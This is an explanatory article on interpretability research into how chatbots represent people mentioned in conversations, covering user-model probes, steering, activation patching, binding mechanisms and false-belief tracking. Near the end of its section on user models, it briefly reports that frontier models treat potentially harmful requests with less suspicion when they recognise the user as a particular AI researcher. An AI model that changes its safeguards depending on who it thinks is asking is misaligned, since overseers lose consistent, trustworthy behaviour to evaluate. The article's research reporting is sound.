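# How Language Models Represent People and Groups Outside the Conversation

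## What it means for a chatbot to represent someone who is not in the conversation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, neural networks that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. People often use them to talk about somebody else, such as a partner, a manager, a brother, or a group like their in-laws or a party's voters. A third party is a person or group, other than the user and the assistant, who comes up in a conversation. An absent person is an individual third party who takes no part in the conversation. The model usually receives only the user's words about that person, which it combines with patterns from its training text. Interpretability research, the study of the computations inside neural networks, can examine whether the model forms an internal representation of the absent person that is distinct from its representation of the user.

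A user writes that her sister Ana is angry, that her friend Bea is calm, and that Ana still thinks their mother's piano is in storage, although the user has sold it. The user asks how to tell Ana. A good answer attributes the anger to Ana and the calm to Bea, and takes into account that Ana doesn't know about the sale. It doesn't assume that the user is angry too, because she hasn't described her own mood. A model could get all this right without keeping a separate representation of each woman. For example, it could go back to the relevant words whenever the reply requires them, or follow patterns learned from letters to advice columns. Researchers can't tell from the reply alone which method the model used, so they examine the numbers inside the model.

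### From words to activations

A language model first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 5,120 numbers in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 40 in this model. Each layer takes a vector *x*, computes *f*(*x*) from it, and passes the sum *x* + *f*(*x*) to the next layer. This running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, and the vector at a given token and layer is called an activation. In the early layers, the activation at "Ana" encodes little more than the name. In later layers, it can also encode a lot of information from the surrounding text.

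Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at every earlier one, then converts these scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the values in those proportions. When the model reaches the second "Ana" in the message, a head could produce a query that matches the key at "angry", and the value from that position would add information about the anger.

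In chatbots of this kind, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activation at the first "Ana" cannot represent Ana's anger because the model has not yet processed "angry". The anger can first appear at the word "angry" itself, then at later positions such as the second "Ana" or the end of the message, where the reply begins. Information about Ana is not held in a single place, so anyone looking for it has to choose a token and a layer.

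### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. Suppose a researcher collects a few thousand messages, half about an angry person and half about a calm one, and records the activation *x* at the last mention of each person's name. She fits a vector of weights θ so that σ(θ·*x*), a number between 0 and 1, is high for the angry people and low for the calm ones. If the probe also works on new messages, the activation at that position contains information about anger that a simple formula can extract. But that information may not be specific to the person named. The message about Ana and Bea contains both mood words, so a probe that responds to "angry" anywhere in the text would correctly label Ana as angry but also mislabel Bea as angry.

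Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. The researcher adds a vector *v* with strength *N*, so *x* becomes *x* + *Nv*, and the model continues from the changed activation. If *v* points from "angry" towards "calm" and she adds it where the text concerns Ana, the advice should shift from how to placate Ana to how to word the news. A vector of the same size in a random direction should not have that effect, and advice about Bea should not change.

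Activation patching, which some papers call an interchange intervention, replaces activations from one prompt with those from another. The researcher runs the model on the original message and then on a version in which Ana is calm and Bea is angry. She copies the activation at one token and layer from the second run into the first and asks the model who is angry. If the answer switches from Ana to Bea, that activation carried at least part of the link between person and mood. Patching has the advantage that the copied activation comes from a real text, whereas a strong steering vector can push the model into a state that no text would produce.

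### The user model and the system model

Much of the research on how chatbots represent people has looked at the user. In *The System Model and the User Model*, an essay on interface design, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) conjectured that the two most important internal models in many systems are the network's model of its user and its model of itself. They proposed a dashboard that would display both. Their opening example came from Portuguese, where a speaker often has to choose a gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT used masculine forms with one user until she mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. An internal feature for the user's gender could explain the switch, but Viégas and Wattenberg did not examine the network's internals. They called their argument "tentative and untested" and granted that the opposite view, that language models are a haphazard collection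 of statistics, was also plausible.

The essay briefly mentions third parties under theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or feel. Viégas and Wattenberg noted that researchers were asking whether language models could do this for their interlocutors or for third parties, and added that the user model is broader, since it also includes plain facts such as age and nationality. *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), a later version of the essay, justifies putting the user and system first on the grounds that an interface can't exist without either. That is a good reason for a designer, but it has no bearing on how much a network encodes about Ana. In a conversation about a family quarrel, her state of mind may well shape the reply more than the user's age does.

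Experimental evidence for a user model came in 2024 with TalkTuner, a prototype chat window with a dashboard beside it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied four user attributes in Llama-2-Chat-13B: age, gender, education and social class. They lacked real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with given attributes, which produced 13,900 conversations. They added a sentence of the form "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained a "reading" probe on the activation at the last token of that sentence. They trained separate "control" probes on activations at the end of the user's own message.

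For the steering test, the researchers wrote 30 questions per attribute. They generated two replies to each question, adding a probe's direction to the model's 20th to 29th layers to steer each reply towards one of two contrasting values. GPT-4 then had to match the replies to the two kinds of user, which it would get right about half the time by guessing.

| Attribute | Accuracy of reading probe | Steering success with reading probe | Steering success with control probe |
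|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The most accurate probes were not the most effective for steering. Steering also had some odd effects. One chatbot had offered direct flights to Hawaii, but after its representation of the user was steered towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were none. With 19 real participants, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man while the dashboard showed him as female. A probe is supposed to measure the model's representation of a person, and this one did so correctly even though the representation was wrong. Likewise, a model can represent Ana as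 furious, and base its advice on that, when she is only tired.

TalkTuner is now part of the field's history, and its probe accuracies are weaker evidence than they first seemed. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on only the wording of the same conversations and reached 0.92 to 0.98, so the probe scores can't show whether the language model has a model of the user. TalkTuner's steering results don't depend on those scores. In *What Kind of User Are You*, Chen, Wattenberg and Viégas (2025) later measured how the user's attributes affect the internal representation and how that representation affects the output, though again on role-played conversations.

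### Reading user models since 2025

Newer work aims more explicitly to recover the model's own estimate of the user, whether or not it is correct. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract such estimates from the model's activations. The decoders did better than asking the model directly and predicted how it would behave after the researchers edited its internals.

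*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for reading and changing what a model has inferred about a user. One frozen copy of the model processes a conversation, and a linear map compresses its last activation into 128 numbers. A second map adds those numbers to the activations of another copy, which has received only a multiple-choice question about the user. Training adjusts the two maps until the second copy's answers match those the model gives when it has the whole conversation, so the 128 numbers must carry what the model has inferred about the user. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering through these numbers flipped 78% of the model's answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random vector, but it also flipped 37% of answers about other attributes. Changing the user's inferred intent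 also changed how readily the model refused requests.

A probe that learns from sentences like "Ana is angry" could fail when the user only mentions that Ana hung up on her. Holmov and colleagues saw a similar failure in the same experiments. They trained probes on explicit cues, and the probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on more text of that kind but 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations (the measure is macro-F1, which counts every category equally and has a maximum of 1). Their training method was similar to that of earlier work, including *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), which had users introduce themselves with or without stating their demographic group and probed the model's representation of them at several points in the conversation.

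Other studies also provide evidence that information about users affects what models write. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared conversations with and without a demographic cue in five models. They found an internal signal that correlated with the change in recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the signal could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics, but whether this left the influence of other cues intact varied by model and attribute. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) examines models' assumptions about users, such as whether they want emotional support. Steering models along the probe directions for these assumptions reduced social sycophancy, the excessive affirmation of a user's actions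 or self-image. This matters for Ana because a model that affirms whatever the user did will tend to describe her as unreasonable. The evidence for the newest commercial models comes from their behaviour. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *User awareness in frontier models* that such models can act differently when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher, for instance by treating potentially harmful requests with less suspicion.

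### Other people in the text

All of these studies concern the person typing. An older claim comes closest to covering Ana. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model, while predicting the next word, sometimes forms approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author "and other agents mentioned within it", and that these representations then influence what the model writes. His reasoning starts from the training data. People with their own opinions and purposes wrote most of it, and a model will predict a document better if it can infer from the opening lines what sort of author wrote it. Similarly, a model will predict a story better if it can infer what the people in it believe. To continue "Ana drove across town to fetch the piano from", a model has to go by where Ana thinks the piano is rather than where it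 really is.

Andreas tried the idea on a toy encyclopedia. A third of its imaginary authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear classifier identified the type of author from the network's state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

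This is evidence about authors. His other case studies, taken from earlier research, deal with a reviewer's attitude to a product, the state of objects such as a beaker in a laboratory protocol, and prompts that describe a truthful speaker. For people who merely appear in a text, he had only sample outputs. In one, GPT-3 wrote that a physicist called Pat correctly predicted that a bowling ball and a leaf would fall at the same rate in a vacuum. When the prompt described Pat as new to the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first. So in 2022 the part of the claim that would cover Ana was based on a model's output, without any examination of its activations. Ana's mistake about the piano has the form of a false-belief test, which checks whether a reasoner can separate another person's view from the facts.

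### Three questions to ask of any representation

A model might encode a third party's traits, beliefs, emotions or group membership, and it might do well on one of these and badly on another. For each kind of information, researchers need to find out whether a probe can decode it from the activations, whether the model binds it to the right person, and whether the model uses it.

Decoding is the easiest to test but the weakest as evidence. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a high score means the information is available but doesn't show how much it shapes the representation. Binding, the link between an attribute and its owner, hardly arises when the user is the only person in the conversation, so the work on user models offers little help with it. With Ana and Bea, binding is most of the problem. Many probes average the activations over a whole prompt, and that average can encode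 both anger and calm without encoding who is angry.

A model can encode something without using it to produce its output. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes recovered the gender of the name at the end of a message with an accuracy of up to 0.717, yet changing the name had no effect on the replies. Similarly, the model's activations could encode Ana's anger and correctly attach it to her without influencing the advice. Only an intervention such as steering or patching can show whether the encoded anger affects the advice.

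Even if the answer to all of these questions were yes, that would not show that a model understands Ana or experiences anything because of her. Andreas makes a similarly limited claim when he writes that language models, when they simulate an agent, have beliefs and goals in the same sense as the software that plans a robot's movements.

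## How traits are attached to named people

Suppose a user writes "Ana is organised, Bea is patient" and then asks which of them should plan a house move. To answer, the model has to bind each trait to the right person. Psychologists study the same binding problem in people, who can see a red square beside a blue circle without mistaking them for a blue square and a red circle. The simplest way to combine the names and traits in one activation is to add their vectors, but the sum doesn't preserve which trait belongs to which person.

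The simplest way is addition. If a model gave each idea its own vector and stored only the sum,

*h* = Ana + organised + Bea + patient,

then "Ana is patient, Bea is organised" would produce exactly the same *h*. A probe could decode all four ideas from it, yet no method could recover who has which trait. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe the same weakness with digits (the sum for 2, 1, 7 equals the sum for 2, 7, 1) and argue that networks use a richer format, the tensor product. It multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another. For the two women it would give

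*h* = organised ⊗ Ana + patient ⊗ Bea.

To read off Ana's trait, one multiplies *h* by a vector *u* chosen so that Ana·*u* = 1 and Bea·*u* = 0. This removes the term for Bea and leaves "organised".

Zhang and McCoy trained encoders of this form to reproduce the activations that language models compute at the end of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". In three models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the encoders accounted for more than 60% of the variation in those activations. So a single activation can encode, at least approximately, which noun is the subject and which is the object. The experiment didn't test sentences about two named people who each have a trait.

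Because every token has its own activation, a language model can also leave "organised" and "patient" at their own tokens and mark each one, so that it can retrieve the right trait later. Most research on binding has looked for these marks.

### Binding IDs and ordering IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model adds the same kind of tag to a name and to whatever belongs with it. They named the tag a binding ID. In their main task, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. If *k* is the number of the pair, their hypothesis is

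activation at the name = *f*(name) + *b*(*k*)
activation at the attribute = *g*(attribute) + *c*(*k*),

where *f* and *g* encode the content and *b* and *c* encode the tag. The tags on a name and its attribute need not be identical vectors, but they have to correspond. "Ana" and "organised" would both carry tag 0, and "Bea" and "patient" tag 1. Asked about Ana, the model would look for the attribute whose tag matches hers.

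Researchers can test this by exchanging the tags on the two attributes and leaving everything else alone. The model should then give Alice's home to Bob and Bob's to Alice. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between tag 1 and tag 0 from 500 samples, then used it to exchange the tags in LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Exchanging the tags on the names had the same effect. When they did both exchanges together, so that the tags matched again, accuracy returned to at least 97%. This recovery is the most convincing result, because if the exchanges had merely damaged the model, doing both would have damaged it more. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

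The tags also worked outside the task they came from. With three pairs in the text, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for that task's own tags and 33% for guessing. But tags from a task whose attributes were several tokens long gave only 47%, which may matter because people usually describe their relatives in phrases and anecdotes. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism.

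Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that such a tag depends on order of mention, and they called it the ordering ID. Their texts listed seven pairs, such as objects in boxes or goods that different people sell. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, they found a direction along which the activations lined up by order, with the first box at one end and the seventh at the other. The first box contained coffee, but when they shifted its activation one step along this direction, the model answered with the stone from the second box. After two steps, it answered with the map from the third. Some shifts skipped an item or repeated one, because each place in the order covers a range along the direction rather than a single point.

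An ordering ID marks the order in which a person is mentioned, not the position of their name in the token sequence. If the user opens with a long greeting, Ana's name moves to a later token, but she is still the first person mentioned. Changing her ordering ID from first to second should make the model describe her as patient.

### Three ways to find the right trait

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 pairs and found that order of mention explains much less in longer lists than in short texts with two, three or seven pairs. The paper distinguishes three mechanisms by which a model can retrieve an answer.

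The positional mechanism uses the ordering ID. When asked what Bea is like, the model identifies Bea as belonging to the second pair and retrieves whatever trait is in that pair.

The lexical mechanism uses the name itself. When the model processes "patient", attention can bring information forward from "Bea", so the activation at "patient" can include her name. When a later question mentions Bea, the model looks for a trait whose activation includes that name. Most people would probably expect a model to work this way.

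The reflexive mechanism covers questions that give the trait and ask for the person, such as "Who is patient?" Because "Bea" comes before "patient" in the text, the model computes the activation at "Bea" before it reaches "patient", so it can't label that activation with the trait. Instead, the model carries a pointer to "Bea" forward to "patient". When the question mentions "patient", the model picks up the pointer, carries it to the end of the prompt and follows it back to "Bea". All three mechanisms are lookbacks, in which the model stores an address at one token and uses it at a later one to fetch information.

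In an ordinary prompt, the three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which they disagree. One prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the other prompt Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers take the activation at the last token of the prompt about Ann, just before the model retrieves its answer, and copy it into the prompt about Tim. The new answer shows what the activation contained:

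| What the copied activation carries | Answer in the prompt about Tim |
|---|---|
| "the second pair" (positional) | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| nothing the model uses | tea |

When the text contained 20 groups of words, position almost alone determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the position the patch had specified, which suggests that position identified the right group only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise and compensated for this imprecision. The reflexive mechanism mattered more when the answer came first in its clause, and the lexical mechanism mattered more when it came last.

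The patch might have produced the "pie" in the table by copying the finished answer rather than a pointer to it. To test this, the researchers changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, a word that the first prompt doesn't contain. A copied answer would have produced "cod". At the layer in question, the patch didn't produce "cod", so the activation held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first prompt. One layer later, where the model had already retrieved its answer, the same patch did produce "cod".

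Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in one formula. The score of the *i*-th candidate is

*Y*ᵢ = *w*ₚ · N(*i* | *p*, σ²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *r*],

where *p*, *l* and *r* are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, and its width σ varies with *p*. Each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights of the lexical and reflexive terms depend on the place. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's actual output. A version with an exact position and nothing else scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every candidate the same probability (0.50).

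The researchers tested lists of every length from 3 to 20 and found that the models relied less on position for groups in the middle as the list grew. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers also put filler sentences between the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and information about position almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. A model needs to do much the same kind of retrieval when a user describes twelve in-laws in one long message, and it would be most likely to give relatives in the middle the traits of those described next to them.

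The mix also depends on a model's design. Every language model needs a signal for each token's position. Most earlier models are uniform, supplying it the same way at every layer, while some newer hybrids vary it between layers or leave it out of some. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 open models. Position was the leading mechanism in all 13 uniform models and in none of the nine hybrids. Position's share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in Gemma-4 2B. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also compared small models with identical training settings. Leaving the signal out of the layers with unlimited attention span cut the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. Such designs were better at collecting several relevant items from a long text but worse at telling similar ones apart. That could matter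 when a text describes two family members named Anna, though none of this research tested such a case.

### Several facts about each person

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied how models track several attributes per person, using texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, a handful of directions were enough to decode which person an attribute belonged to and which relation it expressed. Plotted on two of these directions, the attributes formed a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other. When the researchers moved an activation to a different cell of the grid, the model's top answer changed to match. Disturbing these directions caused many errors, whereas disturbing random ones caused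 few or none. So a model could store Ana's job, home town and temper in neighbouring cells, provided the text presents people and relations in an orderly way.

A model can also keep only a limited number of links. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave open models lists of names with a one-word task each, followed by distracting text. They recorded the list length at which recall fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's score with a single pair. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, this length ranged from 3 to 24, the longest the test could measure. The median was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. Size alone didn't guarantee improvement. Among the older Pythia models, the length stayed between 3 and 6 across a 29-fold increase in size. However, a finer measurement of the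 smaller models showed a clear effect of size and none of training recipe, though it included only three newer models. Commercial chatbots are much larger than any of the models tested.

### Two people on one token

In all the mechanisms so far, the facts about Ana stay at the words about Ana until the model needs them. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) examined whether one token can also carry facts about two people at once. They prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user lists eight characters for a story. Each character has one of 15 traits, such as organised, patient, honest or calm, and a four-sentence description, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, that implies the trait. For instance, one character collects smooth stones from riverbeds and rolls them between his fingers in meetings. They recorded the activation at the full stop of each sentence, at layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B,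 an open model from Alibaba, which gave 32 activations per prompt.

An ordinary probe has one set of weights for "organised". It would do badly if the model encoded Ana's trait in one direction at Ana's sentences and in another direction at Bea's. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a multi-slot probe, which has several sets of weights (the slots) and a router for each character that chooses between them. At full stop *t*, with activation *h*ₜ, slot *k* computes a score for each of the 15 traits:

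*z*(*k*, *t*) = *W*ₖᵀ *h*ₜ.

The router for character *e* turns the same activation into one weight per slot:

α(*e*, *t*) = softmax(*R*ₑᵀ *h*ₜ),

where softmax converts any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The probe then averages the slots' scores with these weights and converts the result into probabilities for the character's trait:

*p*(*e*, *t*) = softmax(Σₖ α(*e*, *t*, *k*) · *z*(*k*, *t*)).

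At every full stop during training, the probe predicts the trait of each character introduced so far, which yields 144 predictions per prompt. Training adjusts the slots and routers together so that the probe assigns higher probability to the true traits. The researchers didn't assign a role to any slot. They kept a fifth of the prompts for testing.

| Number of slots | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.3-70B |
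|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 51.0% |

These accuracies look low because they average over all characters at all later points, including characters from many sentences back. Guessing among 15 traits would be right about 7% of the time. Adding a second slot brings by far the largest gain because the slots specialise. The routers show that one slot specialised in the character being described, which Bogdan and Lindsey named the current-entity slot, and another in the character described just before, the prior-entity slot. While the text describes Bea, the activation therefore encodes Bea's trait in the current-entity slot and Ana's in the prior-entity slot.

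The probe was almost perfect on the current character and strong on the previous one. Accuracy fell steeply for characters further back, except for the first character in the list, who remained decodable deep into the text. Separate probes for each character at each full stop, 144 in total, showed the same pattern with a lower overall accuracy of 50.3%, so the pattern wasn't created by the design of the multi-slot probe.

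The weights of the two slots were almost uncorrelated (*r* = .11), so the direction for "the current person is organised" is nearly unrelated to the direction for "the previous person is organised". The slots also differed in which traits they encoded as similar (*r* = .34 between the two patterns of similarity), so one isn't simply a rotated copy of the other. A probe trained on descriptions in progress could therefore miss the same trait a sentence later, when the user has moved on to somebody else. A feature active in the middle of Bea's description may also concern Ana instead.

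### Which questions the prior-entity slot serves

A probe can decode Ana's trait from Bea's sentences, but the model may not use the trait information there. To test whether it does, Bogdan and Lindsey ran four intervention experiments on Qwen3-32B, each with 200 trials. The prompts described six characters in short sentences: Zed is strong, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny, and so on. In each experiment, they changed either the current-entity information at Alice's own words or the prior-entity information about Alice at Bob's words.

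The researchers first asked the model who came after Alice, and the correct answer was Bob. They then made a second version of the list in which Alice and Carol had swapped places, so that David came after Alice. They copied the activations at Bob's and David's words from that version into the original. This changed the information about who preceded Bob and David but not their names, and the model's output shifted from Bob towards David. The effect was larger for keys than for values. Attention uses keys to locate tokens, so it seems to find the token labelled "the previous person is Alice" and then read the name there. Copying the activations at Alice's and Carol's own words also had a large effect.

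For the second experiment, the model had to report whether any neighbours in the list had opposite traits. None did. Patching wouldn't have been a fair test, because activations from a list with a real conflict might already contain the conclusion that there is one. The researchers used steering instead. They averaged the activations at trait words that followed a character with trait *x* to get a vector *v*(*x*). At Bob's trait, "cool", they added

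0.1 × (*v*(uncool) − *v*(tall)),

which removes the information that the previous person is tall and adds that the previous person is uncool. The model became more likely to report a conflict, and steering in the reverse direction made it less likely. This worked only at the input to the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. It did not work on keys and values. So the model compares two neighbours at a single token, where information about both is present.

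The third question was whether the list contained anyone tall. Alice was funny in the original list, and the researchers patched in activations from a list in which she was tall. This pushed the model towards "yes" when they patched at Alice's words, but had virtually no effect at Bob's.

In the fourth experiment, the model had to name the tall character, who was Alice in the original list and Carol in the other version. Patching Alice's and Carol's words changed the answer, but patching Bob's and David's did not, even though a probe can decode the previous person's name (Alice) and trait (tall) from Bob's words.

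The model thus uses the prior-entity slot for questions about order and conflict but ignores it for questions about one person, although the same information is decodable in all four cases. Whether a chatbot "knows" that Ana is organised while it processes a sentence about Bea therefore depends on what it has to do next. It can use the information about Ana available at Bea's words to compare the two women, but it goes back to Ana's words to describe Ana.

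### "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food"

Going back to a person's own words fails when two links have to share a word. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Most people can quickly work out that Bob prepares drinks, but this is awkward for a language model. When the model reaches "Alice prepares", the text has not yet mentioned what she prepares, and the model can't go back and add it later. It can first link Alice's preparing to food at the word "food", where it also has to link Bob's consuming to food.

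The researchers wrote 100 such texts and asked about all four facts in each, with two possible answers to every question. A score of 75% doesn't necessarily mean that a model has solved the problem, because it can average that score by storing one link per object instead of two. For example, a model that stores only that Alice prepares food and Bob prepares drinks will answer both questions about preparing correctly and guess the two about consuming, getting one of those right on average.

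Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made regular mistakes. Bogdan and Lindsey list GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5 among the models that struggled. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest commercial models in the test, succeeded most consistently. The test sentences use simple words and state every fact outright, and two control conditions suggest that the shared word caused the errors. When each fact had its own sentence, most models were almost perfect. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which has a single "food" but lets the model store one link at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

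We don't know how the successful models do this, because outsiders can't inspect their activations. They might compress "Alice prepares" into a single vector and store two such vectors on one word, keep each pair in its own slot, or put one link on "food" and the other on the full stop. The test also required an immediate answer. A model that reasons in writing first can avoid the difficulty by rewriting the sentence as two simple ones, so the practical risk is probably small for a modern chatbot that reasons before it replies. But ordinary sentences can have the same structure, such as "my sister started and my brother finished the argument."

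### When the user and the assistant both describe people

Bogdan and Lindsey repeated the probing on conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, this time with five slots. The current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared again and followed position in the text, regardless of who was speaking. No slot was reserved for the user or the assistant. If the user describes Ana and the assistant then describes Bea, Ana moves into the prior-entity slot during the assistant's turn, just as she would have if the user had described both.

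Another slot did depend on the speaker. It encoded characters whom the current speaker had described earlier, whether that speaker was the user or the assistant. Research on emotions has found a similar split, with separate vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker. Characters from the user's turns also remained decodable somewhat longer than those from the assistant's. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that training may teach a model that the assistant's reply should depend more on the user's preceding message than the user's message depends on the assistant's preceding reply.

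In another version, the user and the assistant each described themselves in one of their turns, with the same descriptions rewritten in the first person. The probe read these traits from the same slots and about as accurately as those of invented characters. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B didn't treat self-descriptions differently either. This is direct evidence against a separate format for the user's traits, at least when the user states them as one entry in a list. It doesn't cover what a model infers from the user's style or questions, which most research on user models measures.

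### From lists to real messages

The characters in the slot experiments were invented, and each had a single trait and one uninterrupted description of fixed length. A user writing about a family quarrel, however, might return to Ana after a paragraph about Bea, call Ana "my sister" or "she", and contradict earlier statements. Bogdan and Lindsey report that the slot structure broke down when one turn described several people, and that the slots beyond the current and prior ones differed between model families. They also ran all four interventions on one model.

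*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested how a model links objects to their colours as a text gets longer. The test used two objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. A probe at the words for one object decoded that object's colours only slightly better than the other's (by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model), and this advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The model could still use the link after that, and did so by returning to the original words.

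*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) suggests the same for facts that change. The models it studied collected the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, instead of updating their picture of the situation sentence by sentence. Traits may or may not work like this too. If they do, when a user writes that Ana is organised and ten lines later that she has stopped answering letters, the model would combine the two statements only when its reply depends on them, rather than revising a stored description of Ana as it reads.

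## How the beliefs of absent people are tracked

A belief such as "Ana thinks the piano is in storage" is harder to attach to a person than a trait such as "Ana is organised", because the belief also contains a claim about the piano. If the user has said the piano was sold, the model needs Ana's version to predict where she will go to fetch it, and the user's version to say whether the family could get it back.

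### The false-belief test

Psychologists have used stories about false beliefs to test children since the 1980s. In the classic version, a character sees where an object is put and then leaves the room, and somebody else moves the object while she is away. The child has to say where the character will look for it when she returns. A child who names the new place has answered from their own knowledge instead of the character's. The best-known variant is the Sally-Anne test, named after its two characters.

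Ana's case fits the pattern, with the sale of the piano in place of the move. The test works only if her belief is false, because a model that ignored Ana and went by the facts would also be right about a true belief. One correct answer still proves little, since a model might name the first place in the story. Researchers can pair each story with a true-belief version, in which Ana watches the buyers carry the piano out. A model has to take account of what Ana saw to get both versions right.

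Ignorance is a separate case from false belief. If nobody ever told Ana about the piano, she has no belief about where it is, and the right answer is that she doesn't know. A model can give that answer by detecting that nothing in the text connects Ana with the piano, without having to distinguish the piano's real location from one Ana believes.

### Reading two points of view from attention heads

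Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) provided early evidence that language models encode a character's belief separately from the facts. They used BigToM, a collection of short stories for testing theory of mind. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and labelled it true or false twice, once according to Noor's belief and once according to the facts. The two labels differ when Noor misses the swap.

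They fed each story and statement to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained one probe per label. Many heads outside the earliest layers encoded whether the statement was true. For most heads, the probe predicted Noor's view no better than chance, but for a group in the middle layers its accuracy exceeded 80%. These heads can't have encoded only the facts. The labels agree when Noor sees the swap and differ when she misses it, so a probe based only on the facts would predict her view correctly half the time.

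To find out whether the model uses this information, the researchers chose the heads with the most accurate probes and pushed their activations along the probe directions while the model answered. They scaled each push to how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction. The model had to choose between two answers about what the character believed, so guessing would score 0.50. The last column gives the share of stories where the model got both versions right.

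| Model and steering direction | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| "true for the character" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| away from "true in fact" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| "true for the character, false in fact" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| "true for the character, false in fact" | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

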